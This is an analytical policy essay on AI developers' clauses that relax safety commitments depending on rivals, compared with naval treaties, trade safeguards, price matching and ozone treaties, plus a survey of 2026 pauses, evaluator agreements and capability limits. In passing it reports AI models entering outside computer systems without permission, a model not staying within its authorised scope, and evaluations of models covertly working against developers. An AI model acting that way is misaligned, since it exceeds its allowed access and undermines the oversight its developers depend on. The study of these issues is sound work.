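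A developer that matches the safeguards of most competitors is still exposed to risks from any competitor that lacks them, and this matters more for misuse than for accidents. The developer therefore has some reason to require that all competitors be careful before it matches their safeguards against misuse, but much less reason to require this for protections against loss of control. Anthropic's clause does not distinguish between the two.

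Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose a more flexible design for climate policy in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. Each country would pass a law stating how much climate action it will take if the world as a whole takes a certain amount. The mechanism then finds the highest level of effort that satisfies everyone's conditions and makes it binding. Conditions on a total or an average are easier to meet than conditions on every country, so a single holdout can't block the rest.

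If two developers with weak safeguards promise to match each other, both can keep their promise without improving anything. Offers to do more if others do more solve this problem. Suppose three developers each spend 5% of their computing power on safety. A offers to spend 20% if the other two average at least 15%, and B and C each offer 15% on the same condition. Current spending doesn't meet these conditions, but the offered amounts do, so all three offers become binding at once and no developer has to go first and hope that the others follow.

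The evidence that this would work is mostly theoretical. When Heitzig and colleagues tested their mechanism with learning algorithms in a simple simulated economy, the results were significantly better than without negotiations, but the algorithms did not settle on the stable outcomes that the theory predicts. Results in a more realistic climate model were inconclusive. The simulations also assumed that every country would keep its promises. Countries can make promises enforceable by passing laws, but a developer can amend its own framework.

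Whether a promise is binding makes the most difference in the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unconditional promise by one player leads to cooperation in this game. If A promises to be safe whatever happens, B does better by going fast. The paper cites work by Kalai and colleagues showing that promises conditional on each other can make cooperation stable. Suppose A promises to be safe if B is, and to go fast otherwise. If B knows that A must keep its word, B has to choose between a payoff of 4 when both are safe and 1 when both go fast. But if A can amend its promise after B has committed to being safe, A can go fast and get 5, leaving B with 0. B will expect this and go fast from the start.

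Companies that make conditional promises also have to recognise when others meet their conditions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that, in theoretical work on computer programs that read each other's code before choosing, early designs achieved full cooperation only when the programs were exact copies. A cooperative program that differed by one line would have failed the test. Developers' clauses have a similar weakness. OpenAI looks for "comparable" safeguards and Anthropic for a "strong argument", so each company might satisfy its own test and fail the other's. A shared definition of adequate safeguards would remove one cause of this mismatch without requiring the companies to trust each other more.

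A government could change the payoffs more directly by penalizing any developer that goes fast. A penalty of 1.2 would reduce the payoff for exploiting a safe rival from 5 to 3.8, and the payoff when both go fast from 1 to −0.2. Being safe would then be each developer's best choice whatever its rival did, so no developer would need to know anything about the others. The penalty would have to be large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from going fast, and it is doubtful that fines of $1 million would be.

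### When stepping aside ends a race

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause reduces the number of competitors, and its effect depends on how many remain. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, if one of two teams stops competing, the other no longer has a reason to cut safety. If one of five stops, the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 75%, with μ and e still equal to 1.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the pledge's effect depends more on how capable the next-strongest developer is. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, OpenAI has 0.8 and a third developer has 0.5. With e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over its nearest competitor, so it is only 0.1 while OpenAI is competing. If OpenAI stops competing, the level rises to 0.4. If the third developer were at 0.75 instead, the level would rise only to 0.15. The pledge increases safety most when the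 top two developers are close together and the others are far behind.

Assistance can add to this by increasing the leader's capability. If OpenAI's staff and computing power raised the leader's capability from 0.9 to 1, its lead over a third developer at 0.5 would grow from 0.4 to 0.5. In the model, the leader would use all of the extra lead for safety. A real company might use some of it to reach AGI sooner, so OpenAI would have good reason to make its help conditional on how the leader used the extra lead.

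The pledge also implies an attitude that could slow a race before anyone steps aside. OpenAI says in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". A company that meant this literally would have almost no enmity towards a careful rival. With two teams and a lead of 0.1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.4, because the second team is no longer willing to take great risks to overtake it.

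The same paper points out that these are private companies with a strong incentive to beat their competitors, whatever they say in public. Investors who would lose everything if OpenAI stopped have a high enmity towards even the most responsible rival. Sharing the proceeds could lower that enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model of Armstrong and his colleagues to study this approach, with the winner promising in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. If OpenAI's "case-by-case agreements" gave its shareholders a stake in the other project's success, the shareholders would have less reason to resist the pledge, and OpenAI would have less reason to race until the pledge applied.

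If the third developer had made the same pledge, it would also stop competing, and the leader could slow down until the next company without a pledge caught up. A race with many competitors would therefore end only if nearly all the developers close to the front had made the pledge and judged the same project worthy of their help. One well-funded developer that kept competing could leave the leader with little extra time, despite the others' sacrifice.

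## Comparable clauses in naval treaties, trade and pricing

No developer is known to have used a relaxation clause, so evidence on how such promises work in practice must come from other fields. Governments have written conditional promises into treaties on warships, trade and pollution, and shops offer them to customers.

### The escalator clauses of the 1930s

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy, rivals in the Mediterranean, did not accept these limits, and Britain expected their shipbuilding to threaten it there. The three countries therefore added Article 21, known as the escalator clause. It allowed a country to exceed its limits if, "in the opinion of that Party", an outside power's new ships materially affected the country's security. The country first had to tell the other two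 how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

Britain gave notice in July 1936 that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that outside powers had begun or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe. The United States decided to keep the same amount as Britain. The Press Association's *Old Naval Vessels* reported that Japan kept 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. Article 21 allowed increases only in the category Britain had named, destroyers, but more than half of Japan's increase was in submarines. The New Zealand Herald argued that the American and Japanese decisions were really about the two countries' rivalry in the Pacific.

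Britain soon gave looser reasons for using the clause too. In December the head of the navy, Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that Britain expected to use it again to keep five old cruisers, according to Hansard (1936), the official record. He cited "the deterioration of the general international situation" and did not mention any other country's new ships. The United States did not object, and the treaty expired two weeks later.

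Its successor, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of 1936, limited the size of individual ships but not a navy's total tonnage, and Japan and Italy had not signed it. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, the chief American delegate, Norman Davis (1936), called both omissions regrettable but unavoidable. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 14 inches. The treaty had separate escape provisions for guns and for tonnage.

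The clause on gun size worked automatically. If any of the five powers that had signed an earlier treaty in Washington did not accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan refused on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937). It opposed limiting the type of ship without also limiting numbers, as the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1937), had reported in January. Nobody had to judge whether the condition had been met, but one country's refusal changed the rule for all the others. The change also left Britain worse off for having been careful, because it had already begun two battleships with 14-inch guns and kept that gun size, while the United States switched to 16 inches for its new ships.

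Article 25 covered tonnage. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each party could exceed them as far as it thought necessary for its security. It first had to tell the other parties exactly what it planned and why, consult them on how to keep the excess small, and wait three months.

In early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building larger battleships, and Japan refused to give any information. On 8 March Hull (1938) told the American embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He preferred to rely on the article about changed circumstances rather than Article 25. Later that month he agreed to use Article 25 after all, and proposed saying that because Japan would not answer, the governments had no alternative but to accept the reports.

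The reports were correct. Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. Japan's silence was better evidence than a missing safety report from an AI developer would be, because several governments had asked a direct question and a country within the limits would have had less to lose by answering. A developer could likewise ask a rival specific questions before drawing conclusions from its silence.

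The United States gave formal notice around 1 April, according to the Press Association's *Naval Force*. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. Japanese naval circles warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did, according to the Press Association's *Navy Strength*, although Japan had already started building them.

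Hull wanted no new upper limit. The American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported that at a meeting in London on 12 April the French feared this would encourage other European navies to build, and the British insisted that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. On 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The British minister told Parliament that 45,000 tons was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest figure the others would accept, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar agreement the same day. Italy joined in December, according to the official record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

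The new limit lasted 14 months. Britain suspended the treaty when it went to war in September 1939 (State Department, 1939), and the United States did the same in October (Hull, 1939). The escalator clauses can hardly be blamed for this, since Japan had refused to sign the treaty and would not have been bound by any wording.

The three-month wait would be worth copying because it gave Britain and France time to persuade the United States to accept a new ceiling. OpenAI, by contrast, can adjust its safeguards under section 4.3 without consulting anyone. But a three-month wait mattered little to a navy, because battleships took years to build. An AI developer could lose its whole lead in that time, and rivals that jointly agreed on weaker safeguards might also break competition law.

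A more basic difference is that a larger battleship is some defence against a rival's larger battleship, so Britain could reasonably say that it needed larger ships because Japan had them. Weaker safeguards on OpenAI's model only help OpenAI keep up commercially and don't protect anybody from a careless rival's model.

### Temporary relief from trade rules

Trade agreements have the most developed escape clause of this kind. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), from 1947, lets a country restrict imports for a while if they are rising so fast that they seriously injure a domestic industry. In trade law such a restriction is called a safeguard. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, sets out the procedure:

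- The country must hold a public investigation in which importers and exporters can respond, and publish its findings. A threat of injury must rest on facts, "not merely on allegation, conjecture or remote possibility".
- It must show that imports caused the injury, and may not count harm from other causes.
- It may restrict imports only as far as necessary. A quota normally can't go below the average of the last three representative years.
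- The restriction lasts up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the country must loosen it step by step if it is to last more than a year. Afterwards the country must usually leave the product alone for as long as the restriction lasted, and for at least two years.
- The country must try to compensate the exporters it affects. If they can't agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may withdraw equivalent trade benefits. They have to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the restriction follows the rules.

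A committee of members can check whether a country followed the procedure, and exporters can bring a formal dispute.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that an escape clause strengthens an agreement if using it carries a penalty. In their model, two governments repeatedly choose their trade barriers, and each sometimes faces a sudden surge of pressure from its own industries. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks the agreement, and the other retaliates. With one, it accepts a penalty, protects the industry for a while and then returns to cooperation. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself one day.

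The size of the penalty affects when a government uses the clause. Suppose protection is worth 1 to a government in a normal year and 10 in a crisis, and the government would lose 8 by leaving the agreement. If the penalty is 4, the government uses the clause only in a crisis. If it is 0.5, the government uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves very little. If it is 9, the government leaves the agreement in a crisis, because it loses less by leaving than by using the clause.

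Rosendorff and Milner also expect an escape clause to make an agreement easier to reach, since governments bargain less hard over terms they can later suspend. Similarly, an AI company that fears being bound by its safety framework may promise more if the framework includes an escape clause.

In their model, political pressure simply happens to a government. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that this omits important effects, because pressure also depends on the incentives of the people involved. An industry that knows relief is available has more reason to lobby for it. A developer's sales staff could likewise push harder for weaker safeguards once a clause makes them possible. Pressure is also easy to exaggerate. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study agreements in which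 only the government itself knows how much pressure it faces. A mandatory gap between uses of the clause discourages exaggeration, since a government that claims a false emergency may be unable to use the clause in a real one.

The procedure worked in a dispute over steel. In March 2002 the United States put safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on many steel products. The WTO's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate. President Bush lifted the tariffs the next month, more than a year before they were due to expire. The outside ruling was decisive, but this protection has been weaker since December 2019, when the appeals body stopped functioning because it no longer had enough judges.

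Countries have also avoided using the clause. Before 1995, many importers pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily", which required no investigation and no compensation. The WTO agreement bans such arrangements, apart from a temporary exception for Japanese cars in Europe that ended in 1999. Countries can still use anti-dumping duties, which apply to goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices and require no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner cite other economists who call these duties "a poor man's" escape clause. Since 1995, countries have imposed thousands of anti-dumping measures but at most a few hundred safeguards.

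This lesson applies directly to OpenAI, whose section 4.2 is a similarly cheap way round section 4.3.

Compensation is harder to carry over from trade agreements to AI commitments. Exporters who lose sales when a country restricts steel imports have governments that can retaliate, but people who may be attacked because a developer weakens its safeguards have no trade concessions to withdraw in response. A developer could still attach a cost to using the clause, for example by promising to put the money it saves into defences against the same kind of attack.

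### Promises to match a rival's price

Many shops promise to match any competitor's price. Contracts between companies sometimes include a similar meet-the-competition clause. A buyer who receives a cheaper offer shows it to the supplier, who may then have to match it or release the buyer from the contract. The economist Steven Salop argued in *Practices that (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Co-ordination* (1986) that these promises can reduce competition, even though they look like signs of it.

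Suppose two shops buy a television for $400, sell it for $500, and each sell 50 a week, for a profit of $5,000. If one cuts its price to $480 and wins all 100 customers, its profit rises to $8,000. But if the other has promised to match any price cut, the customers stay where they are and the first shop's profit falls to $4,000. Neither shop has a reason to cut, so both keep charging $500. Secret cuts don't work either, because customers seeking a refund tell the rival about the lower price.

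The evidence is mixed. Hess and Gerstner (1991) found that prices at American supermarkets moved closer together and rose slightly after stores began matching competitors' prices. Moorthy and Winter (2006) found support for the more innocent explanation that low-priced retailers use the guarantees to signal their low prices to shoppers. Hviid and Shaffer (1999) showed in theory that a little inconvenience can undo Salop's effect. If customers have to bring proof and queue for a refund, they may prefer to buy from the cheaper shop, which makes cutting prices profitable again.

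This last result carries over well to AI, since the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI requires is a much greater inconvenience than a queue.

American law offers a possible standard of evidence. The Robinson-Patman Act restricts charging competing buyers different prices, but a seller may lower its price to one of them in good faith to meet a competitor's offer. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the seller doesn't need to be certain of the competitor's price, and that this defence doesn't excuse rivals who check prices with each other. A seller can instead ask the buyer for evidence of the offer. Developers also need to know what a rival is doing but can't always safely ask it. A good-faith standard would be easier for them to meet than a requirement for rigorous confirmation. It seems too lenient for safeguards against mass harm, though, because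 a developer that misjudges a rival could endanger the public, not just lose some money as a seller would.

Matching a price cut and matching a cut in safeguards also affect the public differently. Both take away the advantage of the rival that cut first, but the first lowers what customers pay, while the second makes third parties less safe. The public is therefore best off when a price-matching guarantee fails to deter price cuts, and when a safety clause deters cuts in safeguards so well that no developer ever uses it.

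A developer could get some of Salop's effect without the harm by matching a rival's price while keeping its own safeguards. It could promise in advance to charge no more than a rival that skips expensive monitoring and sells its model more cheaply. Skipping the monitoring would then win the rival fewer customers. Matching the price would cost the careful developer money, and the promise would not help if the rival's main advantage was releasing its models sooner.

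### Minimum participation in environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. A country could therefore ratify without fearing that it would bear the costs while most others did nothing. The United Nations counted the ratifications, so no country had to judge another's conduct. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. Every country has since joined, and the world has stopped using almost all of the chemicals the protocol originally covered.

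The participation rule was only one reason the protocol succeeded. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a strong reason to join, and chemical companies developed substitutes.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a similar rule with less success. To take effect, it had to be ratified by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the other industrialised countries had only 47% without Russia, so the treaty could not take effect until Russia ratified it in late 2004. A large enough holdout can therefore block a treaty even when the threshold is based on countries' combined share.

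Developers could adopt a common rule that took effect once companies with, say, 80% of the computing power for frontier models had accepted it. Any company with more than 20% could block it, but the condition would still be easier to satisfy than the "all competitors" condition in Anthropic's matching clause. The Montreal Protocol's threshold had to be met only once, so a country that left after the protocol took effect in 1989 would not have released the others, whereas Anthropic's condition has to keep holding.

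But ozone damage adds up across countries, so two thirds of the world can prevent roughly two thirds of it. Harm from AI accidents adds up in this way more than harm from misuse does, so a participation threshold suits accidents better.

### What separated stable clauses from unstable ones

The escape clauses differ most in who judged their use, how much warning they required, what a party lost by using them and when the relief ended. The Montreal rule is included for comparison, although it governed when a commitment started and did not allow parties to relax it.

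| Clause | Outside judgement | Notice | Cost of use | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21 (1930) | None | Amount and reasons | Others may increase in proportion | End of the treaty |
| Article 25 (1936) | None | Amount and reasons, then three months of talks | Others may exceed the limits too | End of the treaty |
| WTO safeguards | Committee and dispute panels | At the investigation, finding and decision | Compensation or retaliation | Four years, or eight if extended |
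| Price matching | Customers bring proof | Public promise | Lower income from each sale | When the rival raises its price |
| Montreal Protocol | The UN counts ratifications | Public ratification | Not applicable | Condition applies only once |

Whether an outside body could rule on a clause's use seems to have mattered most. Britain went from citing particular submarines to citing the general state of the world within five months, and nobody could reject that justification. The United States had a domestic finding in favour of its steel tariffs but still had to give them up after an outside ruling.

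Notice did little by itself. In 1936, the other navies mainly learned from it how much they could add. In 1938, when the treaty combined notice with a waiting period and talks, the parties replaced the old limit with a new one instead of giving up limits altogether. A developer that announced an adjustment on the day it took effect would be closer to the 1936 case.

A penalty discourages casual use of an escape clause only if it applies to every way out of the commitment. The form of the penalty also matters. Under both naval clauses, the penalty for building more was that others could build more too, so each use made the next more likely. A country that imposes an import safeguard can compensate its trading partners by lowering a tariff on something else, which leaves trade about as open as before. If the only penalty for relaxing an AI safety commitment were that rivals relaxed theirs too,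 each relaxation would make the next more likely, as under the naval clauses.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an exception. A country that wants to keep an import restriction after four years must show that it is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting. None of the increases under the naval treaties had to end before the treaties did. OpenAI could make any adjustment under section 4.3 lapse after six months unless it confirmed again that the rival's safeguards were still weaker. The company would then have to look for improvements in those safeguards, and six months is short enough for them to affect whether the adjustment continues.

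## What developers did in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, no AI developer appeared to have publicly invoked any competitor-contingent clause or cited a rival's conduct as the reason for lowering a safeguard. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training and releases, apparently without any clause requiring it.

### Amendment without use

Competition has led at least one developer to weaken a commitment, but by amending its policy rather than using a relaxation clause. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited a race it expected and did not claim that any particular rival had been careless. A developer that uses a relaxation clause has to make such a claim, which others can disprove if it is false. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that competitive pressure can change a policy, but poor evidence of how a developer would behave under a clause it had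 kept.

OpenAI has had little reason to use section 4.3, because for much of 2026 it was adding safeguards in response to its own models' behaviour. In September, Altman also rejected part of the reasoning behind the clause, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" in a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He mentioned only American pressure, whereas section 4.3 applies to a rival from any country. OpenAI could also argue that an adjustment meeting all of section 4.3's conditions would not be reckless.

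### Restraint that no clause required

During 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. They held back work several times that summer and autumn:

| Period in 2026 | What the developer held back | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: one kind of training for about two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Precaution over Astra's cybersecurity abilities | Anthropic announced a pause of its own on 31 August |
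| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Better alignment and security | OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| From late September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| October | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October |
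| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |

The companies announced most of these measures themselves. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters covered on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal.

It is unclear how long OpenAI's September training pause lasted. At the end of November, TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI whether the pause was in force, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek outlet Infocom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

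Anthropic gave more detail about its own delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

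Anthropic's lead-dependent delay clause does not seem to have required any of this. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, the company had disclosed the postponement in its investor prospectus by 26 October. It did not announce until 10 November that it had met its threshold for a "highly capable" model. Even if the clause already covered a model that Anthropic was about to develop, it required clear evidence of a lead, and Amodei claimed none. He called six weeks "very substantial" given how short leads are. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

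Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. It still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, so customers lost little in the short term.

An earlier case looks more like a developer giving up some of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer that withholds a release loses revenue, but it can still use the model in its own research, so its rivals don't necessarily catch up by the full four months.

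Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin adds that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei's announcement. Google had probably planned and trained at least some of these models before the pauses, and there is no public evidence that it sped up because of them. The Washington Post found that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

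### How far OpenAI matched Anthropic's evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. OpenAI has no clause requiring it to match competitors' safety commitments, so its pledge was voluntary.

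Anthropic has carried out much of its commitment with one organisation, METR. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

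OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.
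- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though Mowshowitz considers such checks the main job of an embedded evaluator. This matters for competitor-contingent clauses because an evaluator who made these checks could report whether a rival's model had influenced a decision under section 4.2.

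The assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging and can't speak freely to all of its staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

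OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day, but two months later it had not matched what Anthropic had done. Mowshowitz thinks neither company gives evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. A matching clause could fail in the same way if it named a practice without describing it, since "embedded evaluators" can mean either six people with an office and broad access or a six-week review of selected tests.

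OpenAI also gave a different reason for the agreements, saying that they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September. It did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is voluntary, but it includes companies that had made no promises to each other. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The companies will choose and pay these auditors, so how much the public learns will depend on the contracts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

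### Proposals for common rules

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them:

- Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
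- Developers would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Amodei wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants even companies that comply to remain liable for harm. Under such a law, Anthropic's duty to delay would no longer depend on what it knew about its rivals.

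A few hours later, OpenAI published a proposal from Altman and Brockman. It would limit how far AI may surpass people and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would mainly require that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

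A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the correct token, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives this as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

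Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring. The milestone could be a replacement for today's monitors, which read models' written reasoning.

Perplexity could give developers the common measure of capability they lack, but companies can't directly compare their scores. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 760, but one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first model scores 0.76 per token and the second 0.95, a score that would make a frontier model look almost level with GPT-3.5. Scoring by character would remove this distortion, but a model whose training data resembled the test would still have an advantage. OpenAI's published figures come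 from its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

Perplexity also fails to capture much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that written-out reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have held back little of the progress OpenAI made by late 2025. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still prefers a perplexity limit to one on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

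Other companies have not taken up the idea. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing. OpenAI had raised a similar possibility in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a collective limit on annual growth in frontier capabilities.

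OpenAI's new proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, each company would probably respect the limits only while it believed the others did, so they would work like another competitor-contingent clause.

### Objections and competition law

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous phase would take six more generations of Claude. Six of the 14-day waits that Anthropic has adopted alone would add 12 weeks in total, while six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants to impose on everyone would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

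Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop an uncooperative company from gaming them. He asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they are good enough.

Others worry about who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI without addressing how to control the regulators, and that the rules would favour established companies with large legal teams. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries instead that the industry would police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf's objection applies more to OpenAI's proposal than to Amodei's, because Amodei's would give the government power to block a model.

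Competition law is also a greater obstacle to OpenAI's proposal. A limit that companies set among themselves would be an agreement, and a court might find it unlawful even if its purpose was safety. Companies that each obey a statute have made no such agreement. Altman wrote in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more confidence in its work. This is plausible for steps that a company can take alone, such as admitting auditors or preparing safety cases, but a shared ceiling on capability is harder to defend without a law or an exemption.

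Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it coordinated a slowdown privately. Scientific American reported that the company had earlier planned to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a slowdown was practical. Government participation might reduce the legal risk, but would not by itself make an agreement between the companies lawful.

### Why the developers held back

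Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses, which came soon after serious failures. TechCrunch linked the September pause to several of them. Incidents explain Anthropic's postponement less well. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Anthropic had already had failures that year, which gave it reason to doubt its security.

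Government pressure probably had more influence on OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI around the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit can't fully explain the agreements, because a former employee saw OpenAI negotiating access with outside auditors before he left.

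Anthropic's stock market listing explains why it publicized the delay better than it explains the delay itself. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Investors may therefore have valued a reputation for caution. But Anthropic had decided on the delay by late October, and it warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

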